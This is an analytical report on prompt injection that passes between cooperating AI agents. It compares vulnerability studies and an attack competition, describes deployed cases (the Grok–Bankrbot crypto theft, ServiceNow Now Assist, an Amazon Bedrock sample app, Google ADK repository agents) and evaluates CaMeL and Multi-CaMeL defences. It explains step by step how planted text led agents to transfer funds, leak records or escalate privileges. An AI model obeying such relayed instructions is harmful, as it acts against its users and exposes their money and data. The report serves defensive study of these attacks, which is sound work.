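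Lupinacci and colleagues found that 17 of 18 models (94.4%) were vulnerable to direct injection, 15 (83.3%) to poisoned documents and all 18 to requests from a peer. These figures suggest that models are more likely to follow malicious instructions from a peer than from the other sources. But the researchers tried six prompts up to three times each and called a model vulnerable if any attempt worked, so a model that failed once in 18 attempts counts the same as one that failed every time.

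The results for each prompt show a smaller difference. The table shows how many of the six prompts succeeded at least once against some of the models.

| Model | Direct | Document | Peer agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 4 | 4 |
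| All 18 models, out of 108 | 80 (74%) | 63 (58%) | 88 (81%) |

The models that best resisted instructions from people and documents followed them much more often when they came from a peer agent. Some weaker models followed almost any instruction, and obeyed people slightly more often than peers. Sending instructions through a peer therefore mainly removed the advantage of the more careful models.

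The peer test changed more than the sender, so the sender's identity may not be the reason. In the direct and document tests, the command came with manipulative text, which a careful model could recognise. In the peer test, the first agent passed only the command to the second. According to the second agent's system prompt, other agents would call on it to complete operations, so a model in that position might obey because running commands is its job, whoever sends them. To isolate trust in peers, researchers would have to send identical text to identical agents and change only the stated sender.

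A further test by Lupinacci and colleagues supports this doubt. They gave three of the models a tool meant only for checking network connections. The direct and document attacks still worked, but the peer attack failed every time because the second agent took the network address it needed and dropped the rest. When the tool had a built-in option for running other programs, the peer attack again worked on all three models. The second agent's tools mattered at least as much as its trust in the first agent.

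Evidence from newer models is mixed. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) compared how ten models responded to the same instruction in a chat message and in a tool's description. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, followed the instruction 47% of the time in the tool description. In chat, it followed it 12% of the time when it had no tools to use and 37% when it did, so the missing tools explained most of the initial gap. With tools available in chat too, the models on average followed the instruction more often there than in tool descriptions, although the difference was smaller for models built for agent work than for general ones.

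*Where You Inject Matters* (2026) tested several 2026 models and found that each follows instructions from a different set of sources. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were all especially likely to follow instructions in Slack, a workplace chat service. In coding tasks, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.6 followed instructions in a project's documentation more often than in its code or data files. Slack messages look like messages from colleagues, so the result fits the idea that models are more likely to follow instructions from insiders, but the test didn't compare messages from human colleagues with messages from agents.

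Two other studies do involve messages between agents. In *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), agents broke safety rules in 22.8% of cases after reading another agent's message and in 1.7% when the message arrived too late to affect the action. The difference shows how much a message can influence an agent, but the study had no human sender for comparison. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents complied with unsafe requests more often when the agent asking had higher status. The requests were for unsuitable text rather than actions such as payments. If the effect carries over to actions, a payment agent may be less likely to refuse an unsafe request from an orchestrator.

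None of these 2026 studies repeats Lupinacci and colleagues' comparison of people, documents and peers. A request from another agent probably gets past some models that would reject the original text, but nobody has separated the effect of the sender from the effects of wording, role and tools.

### Fixed tests and human attackers

Most safety tests of agents are fixed, meaning that researchers write a set of attacks once and run it against each new model. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes the attack based on how the model responds. The two can give very different results. For example, the failure rate of Lee and Tiwari's marking defence rose from 0% under fixed attacks to 76% under adaptive ones.

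*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an adaptive test run as a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The 41 scenarios involved agents using office tools, writing code or operating a computer screen, and in each the attacker controlled one piece of outside content. To win, the attacker usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and then give the user a reply that showed no sign of it.

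Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Their success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. It was 4.8% against Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those last two models have similar scores on a science exam often used to compare models, so general ability doesn't explain the difference. Dziemian and colleagues attribute it mostly to how each company trains its models.

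Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5, the best model, in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results and never in the other 24. Its average attack success rate of 0.5% therefore understates the risk in some scenarios. If every attempt had that same chance, an attacker would need 139 attempts for an even chance of success, but some scenarios would take fewer. A company needs to know whether its own workflow resembles one of the 13, and it can't learn that from the average.

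Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, succeeded on Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 would therefore have received a perfect score on a fixed test made from the Qwen attacks, although people had successfully attacked the model in more than a third of the scenarios. A near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test may mean only that the attacks were developed against weaker models or are out of date.

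Automated attacks show the same gap. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that injections tuned on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. When the attack software could query GPT-5 directly and revise its attempts, about 5% succeeded. On a separate measure, at least one of four independent attempts succeeded in 30% of cases. Four attempts at 5% each could produce at most 20%, so the two figures probably average over different runs.

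Attackers with feedback can also get past defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which adaptive attacks did this.

The competition favoured the attackers in some ways. They could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked for extra safety filters to be switched off. Most models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, and reasoning seemed to help Kimi K2 resist. But attackers had only one turn, so they couldn't build up an attack over several messages. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks.

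The scenarios also did not test handoffs, since each involved a single agent. The risk for a chain can't be estimated by multiplying its agents' attack success rates, because that assumes each agent faces the original attack. In *OMNI-LEAK*, the first agent's paraphrase made the attack easier for the next agent to accept.

### What the success rates measure

An attack success rate depends on what researchers count as a success and what they divide by, so rates can differ even when model safety and attackers' skill are the same. The 8,648 successes in Dziemian and colleagues' competition are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted for judging, because participants submitted only their more promising attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. The published overall rate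 is 12.7% because it is calculated per user session.

In that earlier competition, indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones (27.1% versus 5.7%), whereas Lupinacci and colleagues found more models vulnerable to direct attacks. The results are compatible because they measure different things. The competition's rates are successes per session across many kinds of harm, while Lupinacci and colleagues counted models that installed malware at least once.

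The table compares the main studies of handoffs with the 2026 competition.

| Study | What counts as success | What the result is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Tiwari | The last agent gives the user harmful output and hides the attack, or the agents complete a data theft | Test cases |
| Triedman and colleagues | The system runs the attacker's code | Repeated runs of each variant |
| Lupinacci and colleagues | An agent installs malware in at least one of up to 18 runs | Models |
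| Naik and colleagues | The right private data reaches the attacker's address | User queries |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Usually a harmful action and a reply that conceals it | All attempts, including failed experiments |

These results can't be meaningfully ranked from most to least dangerous. Comparisons are safer within one study, where the agents, attacks and scoring usually stay the same, although researchers sometimes change the measure even there. In *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), a test of data leaks, four models called the function specified in an injected instruction in 46% to 79% of cases. The paper warns against comparing these rates with its other results, which counted only cases where the data left the system.

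The usual scoring can also miss payments that reach the attacker. AgentDojo, a widely used prompt injection benchmark, counts an attack as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal in full. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) describes transfers that went to the attacker's account but had the wrong subject line, which AgentDojo records as failed attacks.

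## What attacks on agent handoffs have been found in deployed systems?

On 4 May 2026, an attacker got Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, to post a reply that a second agent, Bankrbot, carried out as an order to transfer cryptocurrency worth about $174,000. Security researchers have shown that similar attacks can work on ServiceNow's help-desk software, on agents built with Amazon's Bedrock service, and on agents that help to run one of Google's code repositories. They ran the complete attacks on their own test systems, so nobody lost money or data. Of these cases, only the Grok theft is realised harm. The rest are demonstrated harm, which means that researchers have shown what an attacker could do, but not that any attacker has done it.

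| System | Agent that read outside text | Agent with authority | What passed for proof of legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok and Bankrbot | Grok, which read posts on X | Bankrbot, which could move tokens out of Grok's wallet | The order came from the X account that the wallet belonged to |
| ServiceNow Now Assist | An agent that sorts support tickets | An agent that can read and change records | The request came from an agent on the same team, in an administrator's session |
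| Sample application on Amazon Bedrock | A supervisor agent that read users' chat messages | An agent that could open support tickets | The message came through the supervisor |
| Google's repository | An agent that read proposals from the public | An agent that only trusted contributors could start | The comment came from a collaborator's account |

All four systems accepted something true about the sender as proof. Grok's account did post the order, and a collaborator's account did post the comment, but neither fact showed who had chosen the words.

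### How a reply on X became a payment order

The AI company xAI runs Grok. A separate company, Bankr, runs Bankrbot, which sends and trades cryptocurrency for people who ask in ordinary language. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one. Bankr's founder, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said that whoever controls an X account also controls its wallet. That rule is workable for a person's account, but Grok writes its posts in answer to strangers, so anyone who could get it to post a particular sentence had some control over its wallet.

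CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack from posts on X and the transaction record. The attacker sent Grok's wallet a membership token, which reportedly widened the wallet's transfer powers within Bankr, and then posted a payment instruction in coded form. Grok decoded the instruction and published it in a reply that mentioned Bankrbot, and Bankrbot sent the attacker 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency. The attacker never needed the wallet's private key, the secret number that normally authorises a transfer. CryptoSlate couldn't examine the original message, which had disappeared from X, so its exact form is uncertain, but the transfer is recorded on a public blockchain.

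Chatbots routinely decode puzzles, and Grok's reply was harmless until another program treated it as an order. Decoding also removed the puzzle format, the only feature of the message that might have looked suspicious. Similarly, in the *OMNI-LEAK* experiments, one agent's paraphrase hid an attacker's purpose from the next agent.

Bankrbot correctly identified the sender but mistakenly treated Grok's post as a decision by the wallet's owner. It is hard to say who owned the wallet. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, 0xDeployer said that nobody at xAI administered it.

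### How much the attacker took and returned

Reports of the loss all describe the same 3 billion tokens, but value them at anywhere from $150,000 to $200,000. CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto gives $150,000 in its headline and about $174,000 as the value at the time of the transfer. *Incident 1556* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, gives $200,000 and lists another report with a figure of $150,000. The outlets probably used different token prices, between about 0.005 and 0.0067 cents each. The $174,000 figure is the most useful because BeInCrypto ties it to the time of the transfer. The attacker quickly sold the tokens and may have received more or less than that.

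0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had come back, which leaves about $35,000 missing at the $174,000 valuation. CryptoSlate reported that the attacker was apparently keeping some of the tokens as an informal bug bounty, a reward for reporting a security flaw. A group called the DRB Task Force rejected this description and called the affair theft. It said the attacker had offered to return the 80% only after members of the DRB community obtained his personal details. The sequence of events supports the group, because the attacker sold the tokens and his X profile disappeared within minutes of the transfer, and someone reporting a flaw has no need to do either. The remaining 20% was still in dispute when the two outlets published their articles.

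### The warning in March 2025

Bankr had already had trouble with this handoff a year earlier. In March 2025, Grok suggested names for cryptocurrency tokens in its replies, and Bankrbot responded by creating the tokens. *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, counts 17 tokens, one of which reached a market value of $30 million. The entry's AI-generated summary describes Grok as exploiting a loophole, which makes the episode sound deliberate, but one of the news reports listed in the entry calls the token creation unintentional. Nobody reported a loss, and Bankrbot's developers stopped Grok from interacting with their service.

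After the theft, 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankrbot had ignored Grok's replies so that one model couldn't pass injected instructions to another. This was probably the block from March 2025. The developers left this protection out when they rewrote the agent.

Bankr has since put a stronger block on Grok's account and pointed wallet owners to other controls, including a switch that stops Bankrbot from acting on replies on X. CryptoSlate reports that these controls already existed, while BeInCrypto describes them as new. An account owner has to turn them on, and nobody at xAI was looking after Grok's wallet. The block on Grok doesn't cover other chatbots on X that may have acquired Bankr wallets in the same way.

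### ServiceNow agents that recruit each other

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services, and Now Assist is its AI product. In November 2025, AppOmni, a security software company, published an attack on Now Assist by its researcher Aaron Costello. The attack relied on agent discovery, a feature that lets an agent that can't complete a task find another that can.

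Three default settings make this possible. Both language models that ServiceNow offers for this purpose support discovery. Agents that a company deploys to the same chat channel automatically join one team. Each agent becomes discoverable when the company publishes it. One background component then manages the flow of tasks, and another searches the team for a suitable agent. Costello says that most users and even administrators don't know these components exist. A company can therefore have agents handing off tasks in ways that nobody designed or reviewed.

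Costello set up an attacker's account that could create support tickets but not read other people's, and put an instruction in one of its tickets. He then had an administrator ask a ticket-sorting agent to handle that ticket. The agent read the instruction and recruited a second agent, which could read, create and update records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email records to an outside address.

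ServiceNow's access rules worked as designed and would have stopped the attacker from opening the restricted ticket directly. But agents in Now Assist normally act with the privileges of whoever starts the conversation, in this case the administrator. The second agent was a confused deputy because it used the administrator's authority on a task that a low-privileged user had chosen. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test.

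AppOmni reports that ServiceNow's security team called the behaviour intended and updated its documentation to explain it. Costello also considered it expected behaviour under the default options, but told The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site, that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". It remains unclear whether responsibility for preventing the attack lies with the customer, who can change every one of these settings, or with ServiceNow, which chose defaults that a customer may never examine.

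Even with the default discovery settings, the attack works only if the agents' tools can run without a person's approval. If the administrator had been asked to approve copying an unrelated ticket, the attack might have ended there. Costello warned that companies that don't examine their settings closely are probably already at risk, but AppOmni doesn't say how many customers have the vulnerable combination. AppOmni also has a commercial interest, since Costello built a product that watches for such attacks.

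### A sample application on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon's Bedrock Agents service lets customers build agents and link them together. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* reports an attack on such a group by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker was an ordinary user of the application's chatbot, so the attack began as direct prompt injection. The attacker aimed to reach the specialist agents behind the chatbot, which users aren't supposed to direct.

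Unit 42 used a sample application that Amazon provides for teaching. It helps people manage their energy use, and has a supervisor agent and three specialists that forecast consumption, advise on solar panels and reduce peak demand. Bedrock can run these agents in two ways. The supervisor can receive every request and divide up the work, or a router can send simple requests directly to a specialist and only complicated ones to the supervisor.

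The researchers worked out which arrangement the application was using, learned what the specialists did, and got messages to the specialists they chose. In separate tests, one specialist revealed a paraphrase of its instructions and another described its tools in detail. The solar panel agent opened a false support ticket for a refund and credits to the attacker, although it was supposed to open tickets only for solar panel faults it couldn't resolve. The supervisor had delivered the message unaltered, and the specialist had no other evidence of whether the request was proper. No refund followed, because this was a demonstration. In a real company, the harm would depend on whether the person or agent handling the ticket believed it.

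The attacks worked when the attacker had legitimate access to the chatbot, all the agents ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model, and the application used Bedrock's standard prompts. Two protections were also off: a step that screens each request before the agents see it, and Bedrock's guardrail, a filter that looks for prompt attacks. Amazon suggested turning on the guardrail, and Unit 42 confirmed that this stopped every attack. Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself.

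This makes Bedrock the least alarming of the four cases, although the guardrail only protects customers who use it. Unit 42 also developed its attacks with the guardrail off, so an attacker who could adapt to it might do better. ServiceNow's protection failed even though it was on, but the products and attacks were different, so the results don't show that Amazon's filter is stronger.

### Google's public agent and its maintainers' agent

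Google publishes its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a set of tools for building agents, in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone can report problems or propose code changes there, and maintainers decide what to accept. Google used AI agents for some of this work. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how a stranger could have used one of these agents to start another that had more power. Lisichkin works for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems.

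The first agent read changes proposed by the public and could only view, label and comment on them. The second agent, which ran on Google's Gemini model, started work when someone addressed it in a comment, after checking that the commenter was a trusted contributor. The first agent passed this check because it posted from an ordinary user account, adk-bot, which had collaborator status. An outsider could therefore give the second agent instructions by getting the first agent to write a suitable comment.

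Lisichkin tested this in a copy of the repository's setup. The model ignored his first attempts, but a revised one worked. The second agent had access to more tools than its settings seemed to allow, and could run commands on its host machine. From there an attacker could take a temporary access token that allowed them to edit other people's comments and submit reviews, but not change the code. Lisichkin showed how an attacker could use this access to make a malicious proposal look as if people and agents had checked and approved it, though a maintainer would still have had to accept it.

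Part of the chain had already worked in Google's real repository, where another researcher had made the first agent post text that the researcher chose. Lisichkin also gave Google a log of injection attempts by other people. Those attempts are evidence that outsiders were probing the first agent, but not that anyone had used it to reach the second.

Around the same time, Google added another pair of agents with the same weakness. One analysed reports from the public, and the other wrote code to fix a problem when a trusted contributor asked. The analysing agent also posted as adk-bot, so it could make that request itself. The fixing agent had access to more valuable credentials, including adk-bot's long-lived access token and a key to a Google Cloud project. In Lisichkin's demonstration, a report from a stranger led to the agent's token reaching a server that Lisichkin controlled. He could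 not tell from outside whether Google's real token would have let an attacker change the main code directly.

### Why Google paid no reward

Lisichkin reported the first problem on 2 June 2026, and Google accepted the report the next day. On 9 July, Google confirmed that it had hardened the repository, but the panel that runs its reward programme declined to pay. The panel said that a maintainer would still have had to accept the malicious change, because proposals don't merge automatically after a bot reviews them. It also said that the programme doesn't reward reports that depend on social engineering (deceiving a person) to compromise software that others download. The panel credited Lisichkin on its Honorable Mentions page.

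Lisichkin concluded that Google's other safeguards had kept the repository from being compromised, so the two sides disagree less than the refusal suggests. But a maintainer deciding whether to accept a change looks at who has reviewed it, and the attacker could have forged that record. Treasury had the same problem with the altered master file in the invoice fraud. A final human check is still an obstacle here, but a weaker one than if the maintainer reviewed the code afresh.

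The panel's reasons apply less well to the second report, which Lisichkin sent on 5 June, because stealing the credentials didn't require deceiving anyone. By 2 July, Google had removed the affected agents' workflows, although Lisichkin noted that adk-bot's token still had broad permissions. Google judged the impact to be reduced because code from the repository had to pass another internal review before reaching Google's own codebase. It also confirmed that the exposed cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for running AI models, within a project used only for managing GitHub. Google reported a completed fix on 21 July, but it had not decided on a reward for this report when Pillar published its account on 3 August.

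### Was this the first real case?

The Grok theft is a strong counterexample to Pillar's claim that its discovery is the first practical, real-world case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The theft happened 29 days before Lisichkin's first report to Google, both agents were in public use, and the attacker took real money. Lisichkin carried out his full attack only in a copy.

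The Grok case counts as an attack on a handoff because Grok's reply became Bankrbot's input and the attack depended on that. Pillar could still call Google's case the first of a narrower kind, since Google ran both of its agents in one repository, while Grok and Bankrbot belong to different companies and were never meant to form one system. Costello's work on ServiceNow is also earlier, but he attacked agents that he had deployed himself, while Lisichkin found the weakness in a setup that a company was using.

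Pillar made a more careful claim at the hacker conference DEF CON. In *I'll just call you*, a poster abstract for the conference, Lisichkin writes that Pillar believes the discovery is "one of the first documented" agent-to-agent paths towards a possible software supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker tampers with code that other people will install. None of the earlier cases is of that kind, so this claim is much more credible.

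### Mohiuddin's report on trust between agents

In October 2026, news sites reported on the work of Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher. In the Russian article *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* ("AI agents have learned to infect one another with commands through MCP trust relationships"), Antipov (2026) reported that Mohiuddin had shown attacks passing through chains of agents. The reported explanation was that an agent may check a request from another agent it trusts less strictly than outside input.

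Mohiuddin's own paper, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), makes a smaller claim. It is a draft that he submitted in June to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and it is due to expire on 3 December 2026. It describes a pattern he calls "protocol pivoting", in which an injected instruction leads one agent to misuse a tool and then delegate a task to another agent. The second agent inherits the trust placed in the first and deals with an outside service in its name. The draft doesn't report a test of this sequence and calls it an area for further analysis. Mohiuddin did test a scanner that looks for weaknesses in individual tool servers, but only on systems built for the purpose.

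Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations fixed the same type of flaw in their MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to tools and data. The organisations were Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, a French government directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Each server accepted a web address or similar destination from an agent and contacted it without checking where it led. Anyone who could steer the agent could therefore make the server connect to internal systems that outsiders can't reach.

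Google's case is the best documented, since a public advisory rates the flaw 8.0 (high severity) and credits Mohiuddin. Several details of the other cases, including JPMorgan's confirmation and fix, come from his account. He says five servers run by the US federal government still have unresolved findings. The five fixes support his prediction in May that teams with no code in common would make this mistake.

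In these cases, the error lies between an agent and its tool and would be just as dangerous in a system with only one agent, so they don't show that agents trust one another by default. Antipov also mentions a flaw in a server from the security company Rapid7, with a low severity rating of 2.7, but it too concerns the data that a tool accepts. The ServiceNow and Google cases better support the idea that agents trust each other too much, because researchers got one agent to activate another.

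### Counting thefts and demonstrations

Incident databases can group demonstrations with actual losses. The OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* classifies Google's case as an incident, saying the harm was "not merely potential but demonstrated". The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives the Grok theft the same label. Counting incidents in this database would therefore give equal weight to a large theft of tokens and an experiment in a copied repository. AI wrote the explanations for both labels, which is another reason to read the original accounts before using such counts.

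Some blogs tell a story involving a much larger sum, in which an attacker induces a company's procurement agent to approve $5 million in false orders. The researchers' disclosures, company statements and incident records behind the other cases contain no primary evidence for this story, but they concern other events and so can't disprove it. The $5 million doesn't belong in any total of losses without a statement from the company, a court, an insurer or an investigator with direct knowledge. The story resembles the compromised procurement agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, but that was a scenario to illustrate a risk.

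The Grok theft was unusually easy to discover because Grok's reply and the transfer were both public, so outsiders could connect them within hours. If a similar theft happened between two agents inside a company, the messages would be in private logs, where each step might look like normal work, and the company could decide not to disclose the loss. One confirmed theft is therefore weak evidence about how often such thefts occur. The amount stolen in the Grok theft was about 40% larger than the average loss from business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025.

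## Why can agents that are each secure form an insecure system?

A defence can stop outside text from redirecting one agent and still fail when that agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues protected three agents with a strong defence called CaMeL. An instruction planted in a database still got the last agent to email private data to an outside address. CaMeL assumes that an agent's user is trustworthy, but when one agent calls another, the calling agent takes the user's place and may be repeating an outsider's text.

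### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model, the planner, takes requests from the user and can use tools. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text. Ordinary software, the controller, passes material between them.

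Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planner has the controller fetch the email and store it under a name such as VAR1. The planner then requests a summary of VAR1, which the controller gets from the quarantined model and stores as VAR2. Finally, the planner has the controller display VAR2. Because the planner receives only the names, an instruction in the email can corrupt the summary but can't make the planner call a tool.

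Willison allowed the controller to show the planner an answer only if software could check that it belonged to a fixed set of categories. He also warned against chaining, in which one model's output becomes another model's prompt, because the output may carry the injection. He gave this warning three years before *Can CaMeLs Talk?* described such a failure.

The Dual LLM pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values used in them. If a user wants to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in meeting notes, the planner correctly decides to look up the address and send the document. But the quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, and someone who can edit them may get that model to return a different address. Invoice fraud works similarly, by putting a false account number into a genuine payment.

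Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this weakness in 2025 and designed CaMeL to deal with it. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL's planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which runs the program step by step, records where each value came from. If the quarantined model extracts an address from an email, the address keeps a label showing that it came from that email. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies. One policy might allow email to addresses the user already trusts and require the user's approval for any other.

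Willison called his own earlier design "pretty bad" and welcomed CaMeL as the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. However, someone has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start approving everything.

### Where data becomes an instruction

Peters-Gill and colleagues study hierarchical systems, in which agents call other agents as tools. They define such a system as

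$$\mathcal{M}=(\mathcal{A},H,\mathcal{T}),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of agents, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tools and $H$ is a tree showing which agent may call which. The user talks only to the agent at the top. Every other agent has exactly one parent, which calls it, acts as its user and receives its reply.

A control-flow plan is a program, written in advance, that sets which tools to call and in what order, whatever results the tools return. An agent or a whole system has control-flow integrity if it can only follow a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as descriptions of the tools. Outside text may affect which of the planned steps run, but it can't add a step. A single CaMeL agent has this property because its planner writes the program without seeing what the tools return.

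CaMeL's security policies add protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues left them off in all their tests because the results would otherwise have depended on which policies they chose. Their experiments therefore concern only control-flow integrity.

Their example has an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that can send emails and Slack messages. All three run CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asks the system to send a summary of the job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address as well.

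The orchestrator's planner writes a program that gets the applicants' details from the database agent, has the quarantined model summarise them, and asks the notification agent to send the summary to Julie. The database agent's planner writes a single query. Neither planner sees the data, so the planted instruction doesn't change either program. When the orchestrator's program runs, it inserts the summary into the sentence it sends to the notification agent, which makes the data part of an instruction. The notification agent receives the whole sentence as a request from its user, so its planner reads the planted text and adds a step that emails the data out.

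This is boundary laundering, and it happened even though every agent worked as CaMeL's designers intended. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, describes the general pattern. A run can be unsafe even when each exchange in it is valid, because a summary or a delegation can lose information about origin or authority that a later decision depends on.

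Yang and colleagues also warn against blaming every failure in a multi-agent system on the interaction between agents. They suggest removing the interaction to see whether the failure persists. In this example it should disappear, because a single CaMeL agent with both the database and the messaging tools would write its whole program from the user's request, so there would be no second planner for the planted text to reach. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends dividing work among agents because this limits what each can do. But each division also adds a planner that treats another agent's text as if its user had written it.

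### A proof that the problem is general

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that almost any hierarchy of this kind can lose control-flow integrity, provided that its agents can carry out two ordinary sorts of request. They call this the expressivity assumption:

- For any agent and any of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
- For any two of an agent's tools and any input to one of them, some instruction makes the agent call that tool with that input, and then call the other with something that depends on the result. The two may be the same tool, and either may be another agent.

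According to the theorem, if a system has more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, it doesn't have control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it does.

The proof starts with an agent that has an untrusted tool. The system is a tree with at least two agents, so this agent has a parent or a child.

Suppose the agent has a child agent. By the assumption, some instruction makes the agent call the untrusted tool and then send the child a request that depends on the result. The child's planner writes its plan from that request, so the plan depends on untrusted data. In the invoice workflow, this happens if the email agent copies a line from an invoice into its request to the procurement agent.

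Now suppose the agent has a parent that can call it, get the untrusted result back, and call it again with a request that depends on that result. On the second call, the agent's planner reads data that the agent fetched on the first. For example, an orchestrator might ask an email agent for a supplier's latest message, then copy the supplier's questions into a new request and ask the same agent to answer them.

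The theorem proves that at least one instruction exposes the system, not that every task is exploitable. Requests that contain no outside data are safe, and many tasks need only such requests. The theorem also doesn't establish how likely an attack is to work, since a planner may read a planted instruction and ignore it. Under the definition, a plan that depends on untrusted data is a failure even when the result is harmless.

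Protecting agents individually is still useful. In the OMNI-LEAK system, text in a public table had led a database agent to fetch private records. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on each agent in that system, all five of their attacks failed. CaMeL blocks this attack at the start because the database agent's planner never reads the table, so the text there can't make it add a query for the private data. That reasoning is stronger evidence than the trials, since five failures are compatible with an attack success rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The trials also don't show whether GPT-5.2 would have resisted without CaMeL.

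### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a remedy, Multi-CaMeL, that splits each request between agents into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planner reads the message, which is an instruction in ordinary language. The variables are named values that the planner can refer to but not see. The receiving agent's program fetches them by name when it runs.

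The table shows a harmless request to a Slack agent in both forms.

| | CaMeL on each agent separately | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| What the Slack agent's planner reads | "Send Dora this feedback: Your opening hours are easy to find." | "Send the content to the recipient." |
| What the planner can't see | Nothing | Recipient: "Dora". Content: "Your opening hours are easy to find." |

Dora gets the same feedback either way, but the planner reads it only in the first form. In the second, if the feedback contained a planted instruction, the Slack agent would only pass it to Dora as an odd piece of text.

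The researchers tell planners to put anything that came from a tool in the variables, but a planner could fail to do this, so the interpreter must reject any message that depends on a tool's output. This is enough for control-flow integrity. The top planner writes its program from the user's request, so every message in that program comes from trusted text. Each child's planner writes its program from such a message, so the same reasoning applies at every level of the tree. Agents can still send one another data from outside, but no planner reads it, which is how multi-CaMeL avoids the theorem's conclusion.

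The interpreter also keeps a value's labels when the value moves to another agent. Control-flow integrity doesn't require this, but some security policies do, such as a rule that money may go only to confirmed accounts.

Two published runs show the benefit of multi-CaMeL and a less obvious drawback. In both, the user asked the system to visit Dora's and Eve's websites and send each of them feedback. With CaMeL on each agent separately, the orchestrator pasted the sites' text into its requests, and the Slack agent followed a planted instruction to send a link to someone else. With multi-CaMeL, the Slack agent sent only the feedback. But the orchestrator's planner had written that feedback before the system visited either site, and had praised Dora's for its "clean design". Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the task as completed. The runs used different planted instructions, so they are more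 useful for illustrating the mechanism than for comparing the two systems.

### How many attacks succeeded

For a larger test, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the AgentDojo benchmark into MultiAgentDojo, which divides the tools in each of AgentDojo's four settings (office work, Slack, banking and travel) among two to four specialist agents, with an orchestrator above them. Its 97 harmless tasks and 35 attackers' goals combine into 949 attacked cases, which they ran for each model and each level of protection. Without CaMeL, the five models completed about 68% of the harmless tasks on average in both benchmarks, so dividing the tools did not make the work harder.

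| Model | Attack success: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
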